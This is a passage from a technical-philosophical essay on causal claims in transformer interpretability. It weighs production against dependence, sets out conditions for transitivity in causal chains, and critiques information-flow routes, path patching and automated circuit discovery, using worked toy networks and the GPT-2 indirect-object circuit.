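Mueller considers the theory of conserved quantities but leaves open what the quantity might be in a transformer. He sees a possible answer for two other kinds of network, LSTMs and state space models, which carry a state vector from one time step to the next. Components write to this state and erase from it, so causal analysis could track those changes.

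Strictly speaking, a transformer does not seem to conserve any relevant quantity. When one billiard ball hits another, it loses the momentum that the other gains. When an attention head copies information from one position to another, the original stays in place, and any number of other heads can copy it too. An MLP can add a vector that no earlier component wrote, and a later component can cancel it. A head's attention weights from a given position do sum to 1, but this only limits how the head divides its attention, and the information it reads is not used up.

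Persistence is a weaker substitute. The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever a component adds to it stays there unless something later offsets it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that this lets researchers split the model's final prediction into contributions from individual components.

These additive writes come fairly close to production in Hall's sense. Each passes from layer to layer without a gap, which resembles Locality. Researchers can also calculate each write's share of a later sum from a single run, without asking what the model would have done on another prompt, which resembles Intrinsicness.

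### Following the writes back

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, built a method on this idea. They start from the final vector at the position where the model predicts the next token, and ask which of the vectors that feed into it contributed most. They keep the contributions above a threshold, move to the places these came from, and repeat the question until they reach the input. If *y* is a sum and *z* is one of the vectors in it, they compute

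*proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)*

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of *z* is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors in the sum.

In the cancelling network, for example, when A is 1, the input to C is also 1, the sum of the constant 1, B's contribution of 1 and D's contribution of −1. The constant and B each have a proximity of 1, so each receives half of the importance. D has a proximity of max(1 − 2, 0) = 0 and receives none. The trace then runs from C back through B to A, even though removing A would leave C unchanged. Someone who thinks of causation as production could accept this, because B did add to C's input on this occasion. But D subtracted the same amount, and the trace omits it.

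Ferrando and Voita treat attention weights as constants. An attention head's output is then a weighted sum of vectors, one from each position it reads, and each position gets credit for its own term. Whatever made the head attend to those positions gets no credit for doing so.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had already found most of the heads on the resulting routes by patching. Because the method needs only one run of the model, it took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. The agreement suggests that large writes often matter, but it does not show that the method is right where the two approaches disagree. Mueller objects that similarity to a sum is only a proxy for importance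 and may not identify the components that cause the output.

### Nearly everything is a producer

Several heads appeared in almost every route for the Mary and John prompts but were not in the patching circuit. Ferrando and Voita consider them generic components, which the model needs for many predictions. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to compare languages, likewise reports that information flow routes tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components than path patching.

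Without a threshold, the routes would include almost the whole model. Attention weights can be very small but are never exactly zero for a position that a head can attend to, so every earlier token contributes something to the last position in the first layer. For a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP blocks produce 360 outputs, one for each block at each position. The last layer's 28 outputs at the 14 earlier positions cannot affect the final prediction, which leaves 332 outputs with a path to it. If production is transitive and any nonzero contribution counts, virtually all of these outputs helped produce the prediction, as did every word in the prompt.

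Hall would not see this as a problem. He accepts that the big bang is among the causes of today's snowfall, and says we rarely mention it because we are interested in salient causes. But an interpretability researcher who says that the model derived its answer from a particular fact means to single that fact out, so a sense of "produced" that also applies to every comma is too weak.

A threshold restores some selectivity but sacrifices transitivity. Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.03 for the Mary and John prompts. Three successive contributions of 0.04 would all pass, but if shares multiply along a route, the whole route would carry only 0.000064 of the final vector. The method checks each link against the threshold but not the product, so it can include a route that contributes almost nothing.

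Subtracting the results for a second set of prompts also makes the findings more specific. When Ferrando and Voita did this using prompts with three different names, the generic heads disappeared, but the subtraction brings back the contrast that causation as production was supposed to do without. They also made comparisons for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the continuation must exceed 41. Comparing with years that end in 01 made little difference to the important heads, because the model still has to find a larger number, while comparing with years that end in 00 picked out the heads responsible for "greater than". They present this as evidence that patching is fragile, but their own method is just as sensitive to the choice of comparison prompts once they use it to find what is specific to a task.

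### Inhibited inhibitors

Production also leaves out some causes that researchers would certainly want to include. Consider a chain of three units:

*B = ReLU(1 − A)*

*C = ReLU(1 − B)*

When A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1. Setting A to 0 raises B to 1, which lowers C to 0. C therefore depends on A, but only through B. In the original run, B is 0 and contributes nothing to C, so tracing C's activity back leads only to the constant 1. A is a double preventer, like Billy, and on Hall's account it did not produce C's activity.

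This pattern can arise throughout a transformer, since weights can be negative and one component can suppress another. Attention can also produce it. Suppose a head gives two positions equal scores of 2, so each receives half of its attention. If an earlier component lowers the second position's score to 0, the first position's share rises to 88 per cent, even though the component adds nothing to what the head copies from that position. A method that treats attention weights as constants will not attribute this increase to the component.

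Hall discusses a similar puzzle about a neuron that fires only if two others do. If we treat the neuron as a single unit, both inputs help to produce its firing. But inside the neuron, one input may only silence an inhibitor, in which case that input seems to be a double preventer instead. Hall answers that claims about production depend on the level of description. On that view, the earlier component helps to produce the attention head's output if we treat the head as one unit, but perhaps not if we describe each score and weight separately. Researchers set the level of description for a language model when they choose heads, neurons or features as the nodes.

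Dowe calls prevention and omission "quasi-causation" and admits that it is hard to distinguish from causation. Even drowning someone by holding their head under water is quasi-causation, because it kills by keeping oxygen out. He argues that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because both relations support explanation and both offer means to an end. This seems right for language models too. A component that suppresses a wrong answer can be as important as one that promotes the right answer, and an account of the model that left out the suppressing component would be badly incomplete.

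### When a trace is worth having

Tracing production is most informative when tests of dependence miss causes. If two heads write the same answer and either would have been enough, removing one may change nothing, just as the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock. A trace can show whether both heads wrote the answer or only one did and the other was a backup. It describes the actual run and can suggest which components to remove together.

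Tracing information in a model cannot show that the model used it. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a tool that traces a vector in the residual stream back to the tokens it drew from and lets the user edit the vector and rerun the rest of the model. In questions about a city, the state or country was readable at the city's token as early as layer 7, and swapping it there could redirect the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The model did not use that information at the answer position, and the edits were needed to establish this difference.

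Whether a researcher should look for production or dependence also varies with the question. Hall imagines a weak player whose only wish is for the team to win. The team will certainly win if the player stays on the bench and will probably lose otherwise. The player could help produce a victory only by playing, but the sensible choice is to stay on the bench, because what matters for the decision is how the outcome depends on it. Someone who wants to correct a model's answer likewise needs to know what will happen if a component changes, regardless of how much that component wrote. Someone who asks how the model arrived at the answer has a better reason to trace the writes, but will still have to look separately for whatever suppressed the alternatives.

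## When links can be composed

If B depends on A and C depends on B, further conditions must hold for C to depend on A. A trace of what each component wrote does not show what would happen to the answer if A changed. For one pair of components, the quickest way to find out whether C depends on A is to change A and look at C. But a model with 1,188 heads and MLP blocks has roughly 700,000 pairs, and someone reading a published circuit often has only its links. General conditions for joining links would help in both cases.

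### Matching contrasts

*Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* (Halpern, *Philosophy of Science*, 2016) gives two sets of such conditions. It uses structural equations like Hitchcock's and evaluates every claim in a fixed context, which sets the values of everything the equations take as given. For a language model, the context is the prompt.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the actual values of A, B and C, and suppose that both links hold. By the first set of conditions, C depends on A if there are alternative values *a′*, *b′* and *c′* such that

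- setting A to *a′* gives B the value *b′*;
- setting A to *a′* and B to *b′* together gives C the value *c′*;
- *c′* differs from *c*.

In Halpern's example, a student gets an A+, so Cornell admits her, so she moves to Ithaca. With an A, she would have gone to a different university and moved to a different city. Both links compare Cornell with the same alternative university, so they can be composed, and her move depends on her grade. In the threshold example, where B = 0.7 + 0.3A and C is on if B exceeds 0.5, the links cannot be composed, because setting A to 0 makes B 0.7, which keeps C on. The links in the cancelling network cannot be composed either, because C is 1 when A and B are both 0, as it was originally.

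Halpern proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for C to depend on A. Halpern also notes that they correspond to the valid inference in Lewis's logic of conditionals. Like that inference, they explain why a chain holds or fails, but they don't reduce the number of experiments needed.

A simpler version uses default values. When a billiards player's shot (A) moves one ball (B), which moves another (C), the defaults are no shot and balls at rest. The links compose if leaving A at its default leaves B at its default, and leaving both there leaves C at its default. Sparse autoencoder features have an obvious default of zero, because each is inactive on most inputs. But if we test both links by setting features to zero, the contrasts in the two tests will usually not match, because other inputs keep B partly active when A is zero, as the constant 0.7 does in the threshold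 example.

### Bottlenecks

Halpern's second set of conditions requires B to be a bottleneck, meaning an intermediate component that every route from A to C passes through. It also requires that each value B can take results from some value of A. The student example meets both conditions because the student's grade affects where she lives only through her university, and each university in the story has a grade that leads to it.

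To see why this is enough, suppose C changes when a researcher sets B to *b′*. Some value of A also sets B to *b′*. Since A affects C only through B, giving A that value changes C in the same way as setting B directly.

If B has only two possible values, we can drop the requirement about A. B depends on A, so some change to A must move B to its only other value. C depends on B, so that move changes C. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2009), in *Why So? or Why No?*, prove a related result for networks of true-or-false variables, which they use to explain the results of database queries. They define causes more broadly, so that X can count as a cause even if changing it matters only after some other inputs have changed. If the smallest number of such changes is *k*, X has a responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1). When two links meet at a bottleneck, the responsibility for the whole chain is

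*ρ = 1 / (1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂ − 1)*

Two plain dependences each have a responsibility of 1, and so does the chain they form. If each link needs one other change, each has a responsibility of 1/2, and the chain has a responsibility of 1/3 because it needs both changes.

Even when each variable has only two values, links can fail to compose if the first variable also affects the last by a route that bypasses the middle one. In another of Halpern's examples, a doctor treats Billy on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not. A second dose would have killed him, so his survival depends on Tuesday's doctor doing nothing, which depends on Monday's treatment. But his survival does not depend on Monday's treatment, because without it Tuesday's doctor would have treated him and he would still have lived. Monday's treatment affects Billy directly as well as through Tuesday's doctor.

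Conversely, a bottleneck is not enough to compose the links if B has many values, as the threshold example and the dog bite show. If A could be any number in the threshold example, Halpern's second set of conditions would hold. But those conditions guarantee only that some value of A would change C, and perhaps no prompt gives A that value.

| Example | Is B a bottleneck? | Can A give B every value? | Does C depend on A? |
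|---|---|---|---|
| Student's grade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold example, A is 0 or 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Cancelling network, A and B are 0 or 1 | No | Yes | No |
| The same with D = 0.8A | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that links can compose without a bottleneck. In that network, the bypass offsets only part of the effect through B.

If B is a bottleneck, researchers can avoid the requirement that A reach every value by changing A, recording the value B takes, and giving B exactly that value in a separate run. The change in C then equals A's end-to-end effect, because A can influence C only through B. The usual practice of taking B's new value from a different prompt does not guarantee this.

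### What would happen without the cause

Beckers and Vennekens (2017), in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, ask what would happen if A were absent. They use a weak relation called contributing. One value contributes directly to another if it is an indispensable member of some set of actual values that together determine the other. It contributes indirectly if a series of direct contributions connects the two.

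Suppose that A causes B and B causes C. Under their condition, A also causes C if, in the run with A removed, A's absence does not contribute to C having its original value. The boulder fails this test because its absence would have contributed to the hiker's survival. The cancelling network also fails because when A is 0, B and D are both 0, and together these values make C equal 1.

The condition rests on a principle of asymmetry, under which something causes an effect only if its absence would not have caused the same effect. This explains why throwing the switch does not cause the train to arrive. Leaving the switch alone would also have brought the train there, by the other track, so neither choice is more a cause of the arrival than the other.

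Beckers and Vennekens prove that, if both links are dependences, their condition holds exactly when C depends on A, so checking it also requires the run with A changed. Their condition goes further than Halpern's conditions when the effect has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose an assassin puts cyanide in someone's coffee, and an accomplice adds a liquid that reacts with the coffee to form arsenic. The victim would have died without the liquid, but its absence could not have contributed to the death, so the liquid counts as a cause. This makes the condition too permissive for a researcher who wants to know whether the answer would change.

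The principle also leads Beckers and Vennekens to disagree with Hitchcock about the trainee assassin. Once the bullet has its own variable, the equations have the same form as those for the train and the switch. The two conclude that the trainee did not cause the death if the supervisor was certain to shoot and hit. They think people who say otherwise are imagining a supervisor who might miss or lose her nerve. In a language model, a researcher can check whether a backup would work by removing a component and running the model. By Beckers and Vennekens's standard, the component does not cause an answer if removing it activates a backup that gives the same answer.

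### How often dependence fails in networks

Mueller uses Halpern's conditions to argue that dependence in neural networks will usually not be transitive. His reasoning has four premises:

1. Either of Halpern's two sets would guarantee that C depends on A.
2. The first set needs a value of A that makes B take a particular value. Many neurons influence B at the same time, so A alone is unlikely to do this.
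3. The second set needs a bottleneck. If B is in a layer of *n* neurons between A and C, there are *n* routes from A to C, and this number grows exponentially with the number of layers in between.
4. There is no reason to expect bottlenecks among neurons, attention heads or sparse autoencoder features.

He concludes that researchers should assume by default that dependence is not transitive, unless B is a bottleneck.

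The premise about B's many inputs is doubtful, because Halpern's conditions apply in a fixed context. On one prompt, B's other inputs have definite values, so each value of A gives B a definite value. A does not have to determine B on its own. Suppose that B is the sum of 1,000 inputs that are all 1, A is one of them, and C is 2B. Setting A to 0 lowers B from 1,000 to 999 and C from 2,000 to 1,998. A's effect is relatively small because B has so many other inputs, but the links still compose. Since the first set of conditions is necessary as well as sufficient, claiming that it rarely holds amounts to claiming that end-to-end dependence is rare, and the number of inputs to B is no reason to believe that.

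Mueller writes the conditions as entailments and leaves out Halpern's context. If A = *a* had to give B = *b* on every prompt, his premise would be very plausible. It would then apply to claims about what A does in general, which need more than one prompt anyway. As we saw above, B's other inputs also cause problems when a researcher tests each link by setting a component to zero. Those problems come from mismatched contrasts, and matching the contrasts removes them.

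The premises about bottlenecks are much stronger. Skip connections add more routes than Mueller counts, and by Halpern's definition a route exists if its links work under at least one setting of the other variables. An attention head that ignores a position on one prompt can therefore still provide a bypass. Without a bottleneck, the links are not guaranteed to compose, but they still can. Halpern says that effects along several paths may or may not cancel, and Mueller describes the bottleneck conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

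Mueller's argument therefore supports his advice not to take transitivity for granted, but it does not show that transitivity usually fails. He does not measure how often it fails, and he leaves the frequency of interpretable bottlenecks to future work. Halpern, by contrast, thinks everyday causation is typically transitive, but he bases this on introspection and an informal poll of colleagues. Neither of them establishes how often links compose inside a trained model.

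### The residual stream as a bottleneck

Mueller suggests that the residual stream is a bottleneck in every transformer. It contains all the information available after a layer, so he says that chains would be transitive if B were the entire residual vector. He adds that such a large unit is hard to interpret.

For this to work, B has to include the stream at every token position, since later attention heads can read from any earlier position. B is then a bottleneck between any component before that point and any component after it. But B can take many values, and A can produce only a few of them. A may also change the stream in a direction that does not affect C.

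Let B be a vector with two entries, the first equal to A and the second always 1, and let C equal the second entry. When A is 1, B is (1, 1) and C is 1. Setting A to 0 changes B to (0, 1), so B depends on A. Setting B to (0, 0) changes C to 0, so C depends on B. But C does not depend on A, even though every route from A to C goes through B. Using the whole residual stream as the middle item therefore does not restore transitivity unless the researcher also sets it to the value that A's change produces.

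Without that precaution, the second link is almost uninformative. If researchers replace the whole stream after some layer with its values from another prompt, the rest of the model does exactly what it did on that prompt. So whenever the two prompts lead to different answers, researchers will find that the stream affects the answer, whichever layer they choose.

### Linear links

Simple algebra shows what can go wrong when effects are matters of degree. Suppose first that each component is a single number and each link is linear with a fixed weight:

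*B = b₀ + pA*

*C = c₀ + qB*

Changing A by *δ* changes B by *pδ* and C by *pqδ*. The effect along this path is the product of its two links, so it is zero only if one of them is zero. A longer chain has more factors. Mismatched contrasts cannot make the effect zero either, because a smaller change in B still produces a proportionally smaller change in C.

If a bypass is added so that *C = c₀ + qB + rA*, the total effect of A on C is *pq + r* per unit, which is zero if *r = −pq*. With more routes, the total effect is found by multiplying the links along each path and adding the results. In the cancelling network, the path through B contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the path through D contributes 1 × (−1) = −1. The ReLU does not change these values, because its input never goes below zero in these runs.

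With weights chosen at random, an exact zero would practically never occur, but training may favour components that offset one another.

If B is a vector, even a single path can have no effect. Let A add *u* to the vector for each unit of A, and let C read it by multiplying each entry by the corresponding entry of *v* and adding the results:

*B = b₀ + Au*

*C = c₀ + v · B*

The effect of A on C is *v · u*. In the example from the residual stream, *u* is (1, 0) and *v* is (0, 1), so the dot product is 0 although neither vector is zero. It is also 0 if *u* is (1, 1) and *v* is (1, −1). This second case is the cancelling network with B and D combined into one component.

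Small products also arise easily. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 3 per cent of the maximum, although the directions in a trained model are not random.

A transformer's attention weights and activation functions respond to the input, so the model is not linear unless researchers freeze them, as they do for attribution graphs. If strong links can combine to produce no effect in a linear network, they can also do so in a nonlinear one, so the algebra still gives a lower bound on the problem.

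### Cut-offs

Mueller argues that these difficulties remain even if causation comes in degrees, as Lewis's notion of influence allows. Networks are continuous, so researchers can give each link a strength, but those strengths do not carry over to the chain. A can strongly influence B, and B can strongly influence the output, while A has very little effect on the output, perhaps because A also triggers a mechanism that counteracts B. Most methods also keep only effects above some threshold, which turns the continuous measurements back into a yes-or-no graph.

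The linear case supports him on both points, and it shows that cut-offs cause problems even when no effects cancel. If a chain has four links and each passes on half of any change, the end-to-end effect is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. This falls below a cut-off of 0.1, even though the effect of each link is well above it.

The resulting graph depends on which effects the researcher tests. If the researcher tests each component's effect on the next one, the graph shows a complete chain, even though its end-to-end effect is below the cut-off. If the researcher tests each component's effect on the output, the four values are 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, from the earliest component to the last. The earliest component is then below the cut-off and missing from the graph, so the second appears to have no cause.

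Such losses are easier to deal with than cancellation because, in a chain of linear links without a bypass, multiplying the link strengths gives the end-to-end effect. If there is a bypass, that product leaves out the bypass's effect, so it isn't the total effect. A weak path also doesn't prove that A is unimportant, since sixteen paths of strength 0.0625 with the same sign add up to 1.

### Succession features in Pythia 70M

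Mueller gives an example of a component that seems to have no cause. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their method keeps a feature only if its estimated effect on the output measure passes a threshold, and it filters the connections between features separately.

The circuit contains two mechanisms, one that copies elements from earlier in the list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second begins with an attention feature in layer 3 that has no incoming connections. The circuit therefore shows that this succession feature helps produce "4", but not how the model detects a sequence in the prompt.

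Mueller ran the same method again with a different target. Instead of the probability of the next token, he measured the activation of the succession feature itself. The new graph contained features and connections that the original had lacked:

- features in layer 0 that detect particular numbers feed features in layer 1 that detect sequences of numbers in any order, and these feed features in layer 2 that detect increasing sequences;
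- features in layer 0 that respond to all commas feed features in layer 1 that respond only to commas in lists of numbers, and these feed features in layer 2 that respond to both the commas and the items in such lists.

The graph helped Mueller interpret the succession feature, which now appeared to respond mainly to sequences of numbers. The graph also included features that respond inside citations of a certain format. He suspects that these reflect the many such citations in the sample more than how the model continues lists in general.

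This evidence is limited. Mueller calls it an anecdote, and he labelled the features by hand, based on what activated them and which tokens they promoted. The effects are also estimates, because testing nearly 600,000 features one at a time would have taken too long. Each estimate multiplies the change in a feature by the slope of the target with respect to that feature. Marks and colleagues found that the simplest version of this method underestimates effects in the earliest layers, where the number detectors are, so both studies used a more accurate version that averages the slope over several points.

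The example does not show that dependence fails to be transitive. The number detectors may have affected the prediction of "4" by an amount below the original threshold, as the earliest component does in the chain of four links. Mueller does not report the detectors' effects on the prediction. One of his graphs gives evidence that the number detectors affect the succession feature, and another gives evidence that the succession feature affects the output. The claim that the number detectors affect the output through the succession feature would still need its own test, even though joining the two graphs would give an appealing explanation of the whole process.

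### Which links to keep

Researchers who keep only features that measurably affect the output may lose the ones that explain how later features arise. Keeping every local link avoids this loss, but the graph becomes too large to interpret and takes much more computation to find.

Mueller thinks the choice should depend on the purpose. Editing or pruning a model may require only the components that affect its output, but anyone who wants to predict how it will behave on new inputs should keep at least some local links, because these show what the intermediate features respond to. He compares leaving them out to saying that the hiker ducked and survived without mentioning the boulder. To keep the graph small, he recommends using varied data and checking the results on separate data that differ in controlled ways, so that features specific to one kind of text drop out. If too many candidates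 remain, he would favour those that most shorten the description of what the model does. By that standard, the number-list features matter more than the citation features.

He also recommends reading each connection as only a local claim, unless the method defines it as an effect on the output, as Marks and colleagues do. If two components have no direct connection, he advises staying agnostic about whether one depends on the other, except where the components in between "are a causal bottleneck and/or can be determined by A". The "or" is too permissive. The chain fails both in the threshold example, where B is a bottleneck, and in the cancelling network, where A completely determines B. Researchers need both conditions, and even then they learn only that some change to A would affect C. To find out whether a particular change does, they have to make it and measure C.

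## What path patching tests and what it leaves to inference

Path patching can measure how much of A's end-to-end effect travels through B. However, the name covers two procedures that support different conclusions. In one, researchers send a change along a complete route from the prompt to the answer. In the other, they work back from the answer, test the route one section at a time, and then infer the complete route from the separate results.

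### A copy of the input for each path

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the Mary and John prompts. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from input to output. Their worked example has two layers, *f₀* and *f₁*, with a skip connection around each:

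*h(x) = f₀(x) + x*

*G(x) = f₁(h(x)) + h(x)*

Written out in full, *G(x)* is *f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x*. The input occurs four times, and a different path to the output starts at each occurrence. The method then has three steps:

1. Give each path its own copy of the input: *T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀*.
2. Decide which paths are supposed to matter. Feed the original prompt, *x*, to their copies and the changed prompt, *x′*, to all the others.
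3. Compute the output, *P(x, x′)*, and compare it with the model's ordinary output, *G(x)*.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the second layer doesn't use what the first layer computes. Then only the path through both layers is unimportant, so only *x₃* becomes *x′*, and the output is *f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x*. In the same run, the second layer receives the first layer's changed value, while the output receives its original value. Activation patching cannot do this, because it replaces the layer's value everywhere it is used.

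Real networks have too many paths to copy one by one. But all the unimportant paths share the same changed prompt, so the software can compute a repeated term once and reuse it.

Few hypotheses about a real model will reproduce its output exactly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore measure the average unexplained effect,

*AUE = E[δ(G(x), P(x, x′))]*

where *δ* is some measure of the difference between two outputs and *E* is the average over many pairs of prompts. They divide this by the average total effect, which is the same quantity when every path receives the changed prompt. One minus the result is the proportion that the hypothesis explains.

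Path patching uses the same calculation as Judea Pearl's path-specific effects. Pearl holds the unselected paths at a reference value and sends a new value along the selected ones, which are the paths Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call unimportant. The calculation gives the patched output, and subtracting the original output gives the effect. A test of a whole path does not assume that causation is transitive. Each component on the path receives exactly the value that the change before it produces, so the experiment measures the composition directly.

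### Two path effects that add up to nothing

In the cancelling network, let *a₁* be the copy of A that goes through B and *a₂* the copy that goes through D. Then *C = ReLU(1 + a₁ − a₂)*. A's original value is 1, and its changed value is 0.

| Paths that receive the change | *a₁* | *a₂* | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Through D | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

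A's effect on C is −1 through B and +1 through D, but its end-to-end effect is 0. The effect through B is real, and Hitchcock's test for an active route also detects it, but this effect does not show that changing A would change C.

The average unexplained effect is lower for the hypothesis that no path in this network matters than for the hypothesis that only the path through B matters. Under the first hypothesis, both copies receive 0, C stays at 1, and nothing is left unexplained. Under the second, the copy for D receives 0, C rises to 2, and the unexplained effect is 1. With the weaker bypass D = 0.8A, the second hypothesis has an unexplained effect of 0.8, four times the end-to-end effect of 0.2, so the proportion explained is −300 per cent.

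Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues deliberately count a set of paths as unimportant if the effects roughly cancel on the chosen data, as they would if one layer erased what an earlier layer had written. They warn that the cancellation may not hold on other data. This is reasonable for someone who wants a simpler network with the same outputs, but someone who wants to know how the model works would miss both of the opposing effects. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports such cancellation outside toy examples, between excitation and inhibition in networks that model retinal ganglion cells.

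### Working back from the answer

GPT-2 small has millions of paths, and Wang and colleagues found it easiest to work backward from the answer. In the Mary and John prompts, which mention John twice and Mary once, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit of the wrong name. The changed prompts used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and nothing in the prompt indicated who should get the drink.

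At each stage they looked for senders, the heads that directly influence a given receiver. A receiver is either the final residual stream or one kind of input to some later heads. An attention head has three kinds: its queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. For each sender and receiver, Wang and colleagues did the following:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
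2. Run the original prompt with the sender at its value from the changed prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Save the value that the receiver would take.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver at the saved value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The freezing blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head, but not routes through MLPs, so a "direct" connection between two heads may include several MLPs.

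Wang and colleagues began their search at the final residual stream. Three heads pushed the output strongly toward the right name, and two pushed it away. The first three, called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it. The team then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found four. These are called S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) because they keep the name movers from attending to "John". Four more heads influence the S-inhibition heads' values. Two of these, the duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". Two previous-token heads influence the induction heads' keys by marking that word as the one that follows "John".

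Because step 3 measures the final answer, a stage tests more than one link. Each stage shows that a change in the sender reaches the answer through the receiver, but not which route the change takes after the receiver, because every later component can change in response.

| Senders | Receiver | What the experiment measured | What joining the stages adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Final residual stream | Effect on the answer without any later head | Nothing |
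| S-inhibition heads | Name movers' queries | Effect on the answer through those queries | The name movers write the change straight to the output |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | S-inhibition heads' values | Effect on the answer through those values | The change continues through the name movers' queries |
| Previous-token heads | Induction heads' keys | Effect on the answer through those keys | The change continues through the S-inhibition heads and then the name movers |

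The inferences in the last column get longer as the search moves away from the answer. Wang and colleagues state that the S-inhibition heads and name movers mediate the effect of the previous-token heads, but no experiment sent a change along that route alone. Even the short inference for the S-inhibition heads could be partly wrong, because some later heads also respond to the name movers' output. The main evidence for which words the earliest heads read is their attention patterns. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for some further checks, such as whether the duplicate-token heads work by detecting a match between two tokens.

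One of their experiments makes the longer chain more credible. They compared its results with the fall in logit difference from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from sentences that altered only the position signal for the first "John" produced at least 88 per cent of that fall. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8 per cent. This fits a chain in which the S-inhibition heads pass the position on. But the experiment changed the earlier heads for every component that reads them, so it does not show that the effect went only through the S-inhibition heads.

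The search also found that the two duplicate-token heads support the right answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads but appear to have the opposite effect through the keys. Reporting only the effect through the values would overstate how much the duplicate-token heads help.

After the search, Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by replacing every head outside it with an average value. The remaining 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. But this test left the connections between those heads in place, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that a list of components cannot distinguish circuits that connect the same components differently. The test was also fairly easy to pass, since a simpler circuit without two of the seven classes of heads did about as well. The 87 per cent figure compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions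 on different prompts could cancel, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note.

### When the contrast changes between stages

The stepwise search usually joins stages whose contrasts do not match. B takes its full value from the changed prompt when it is the sender, but takes the value that results from changing A alone when it is the receiver.

A small example shows how this can produce a path that carries nothing. B holds two numbers, (1, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 0) on the changed one. A supplies only the first number. Two later components, F and C, read B. F adds the first number to the output and C adds the second, so the output on the original prompt is 2.

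- If we send B's changed value to C, the output falls to 1. The search records a connection from B to C.
- If we send A's changed value to B, then B becomes (0, 1), F falls to 0 and the output falls to 1. The search records a connection from A to B.
- If we send A's change along the whole path through B and C, the output stays at 2, because C reads only the second number.

Both recorded connections are correct, and each affects the output. But A's effect goes through F, so the route from A through B and C to the output is an artefact of joining the two connections.

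Something similar happens with the S-inhibition heads, whose output carries one signal for the position of the first "John" and another for the name itself. The changed prompts alter both signals when the S-inhibition heads are the senders. When the S-inhibition heads are the receivers, the duplicate-token and induction heads seem to alter mainly the position signal, since changing the name alone had little effect.

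The joined path is probably sound in this case. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, changing the name and position signals separately. Randomizing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, while inverting the position signal lowered it to −0.99 and redirected the name movers' attention. So the name movers respond to the part of the signal that the earlier heads control. We know this from the separate-signal experiments; the stepwise search could not have established it.

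### Automated pruning

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, does a similar search by computer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it starts at the output and patches one edge at a time. The score of the edge from component *i* to component *j* is

*sᵢⱼ = M(original run) − M(run with the edge patched)*

where *M* is an output measure such as the logit difference. If the size of the score is below a cut-off, the program deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that lead into *i*.

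In the cancelling network, a cut-off of 0.5 would keep all four edges, because patching any one of them changes C by 1. The graph would show two unbroken chains from A to C, although changing A has no effect on C. The signs of the scores would hint at the problem, but the cut-off uses only their size.

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, treats exact patching as impractical for larger models. Many researchers instead use edge attribution patching, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) does. Like the estimates for features in Pythia 70M, it multiplies a change in activation by a slope, in this case the slope of *M* with respect to *j*'s input. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), this requires only a forward and a backward pass through the model, but the result is a linear approximation.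 Researchers then rank the edges and, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), generally keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves the behaviour to a target level, usually 80 per cent or more.

Such a ranking does not guarantee connected chains. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that keeping the top edges often leaves components with no incoming or no outgoing edges, which must then be dropped, and it proposes a greedy search that avoids this. An unbroken path in the resulting graph is therefore partly a product of the selection rule. Two later papers refine the choice of edges, but neither refinement tests whether the edges compose. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores edges between different token positions separately, which a claim about one particular word in the prompt would need. *Findings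 of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a rule that reserves a fixed proportion of the circuit for edges with positive scores.

*APP* (2025) describes path patching as replacing the activations of individual components, and *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) as patching one head while freezing the others. Neither description involves following a change through two named heads in a row, so it is also worth checking what a paper means by "path".

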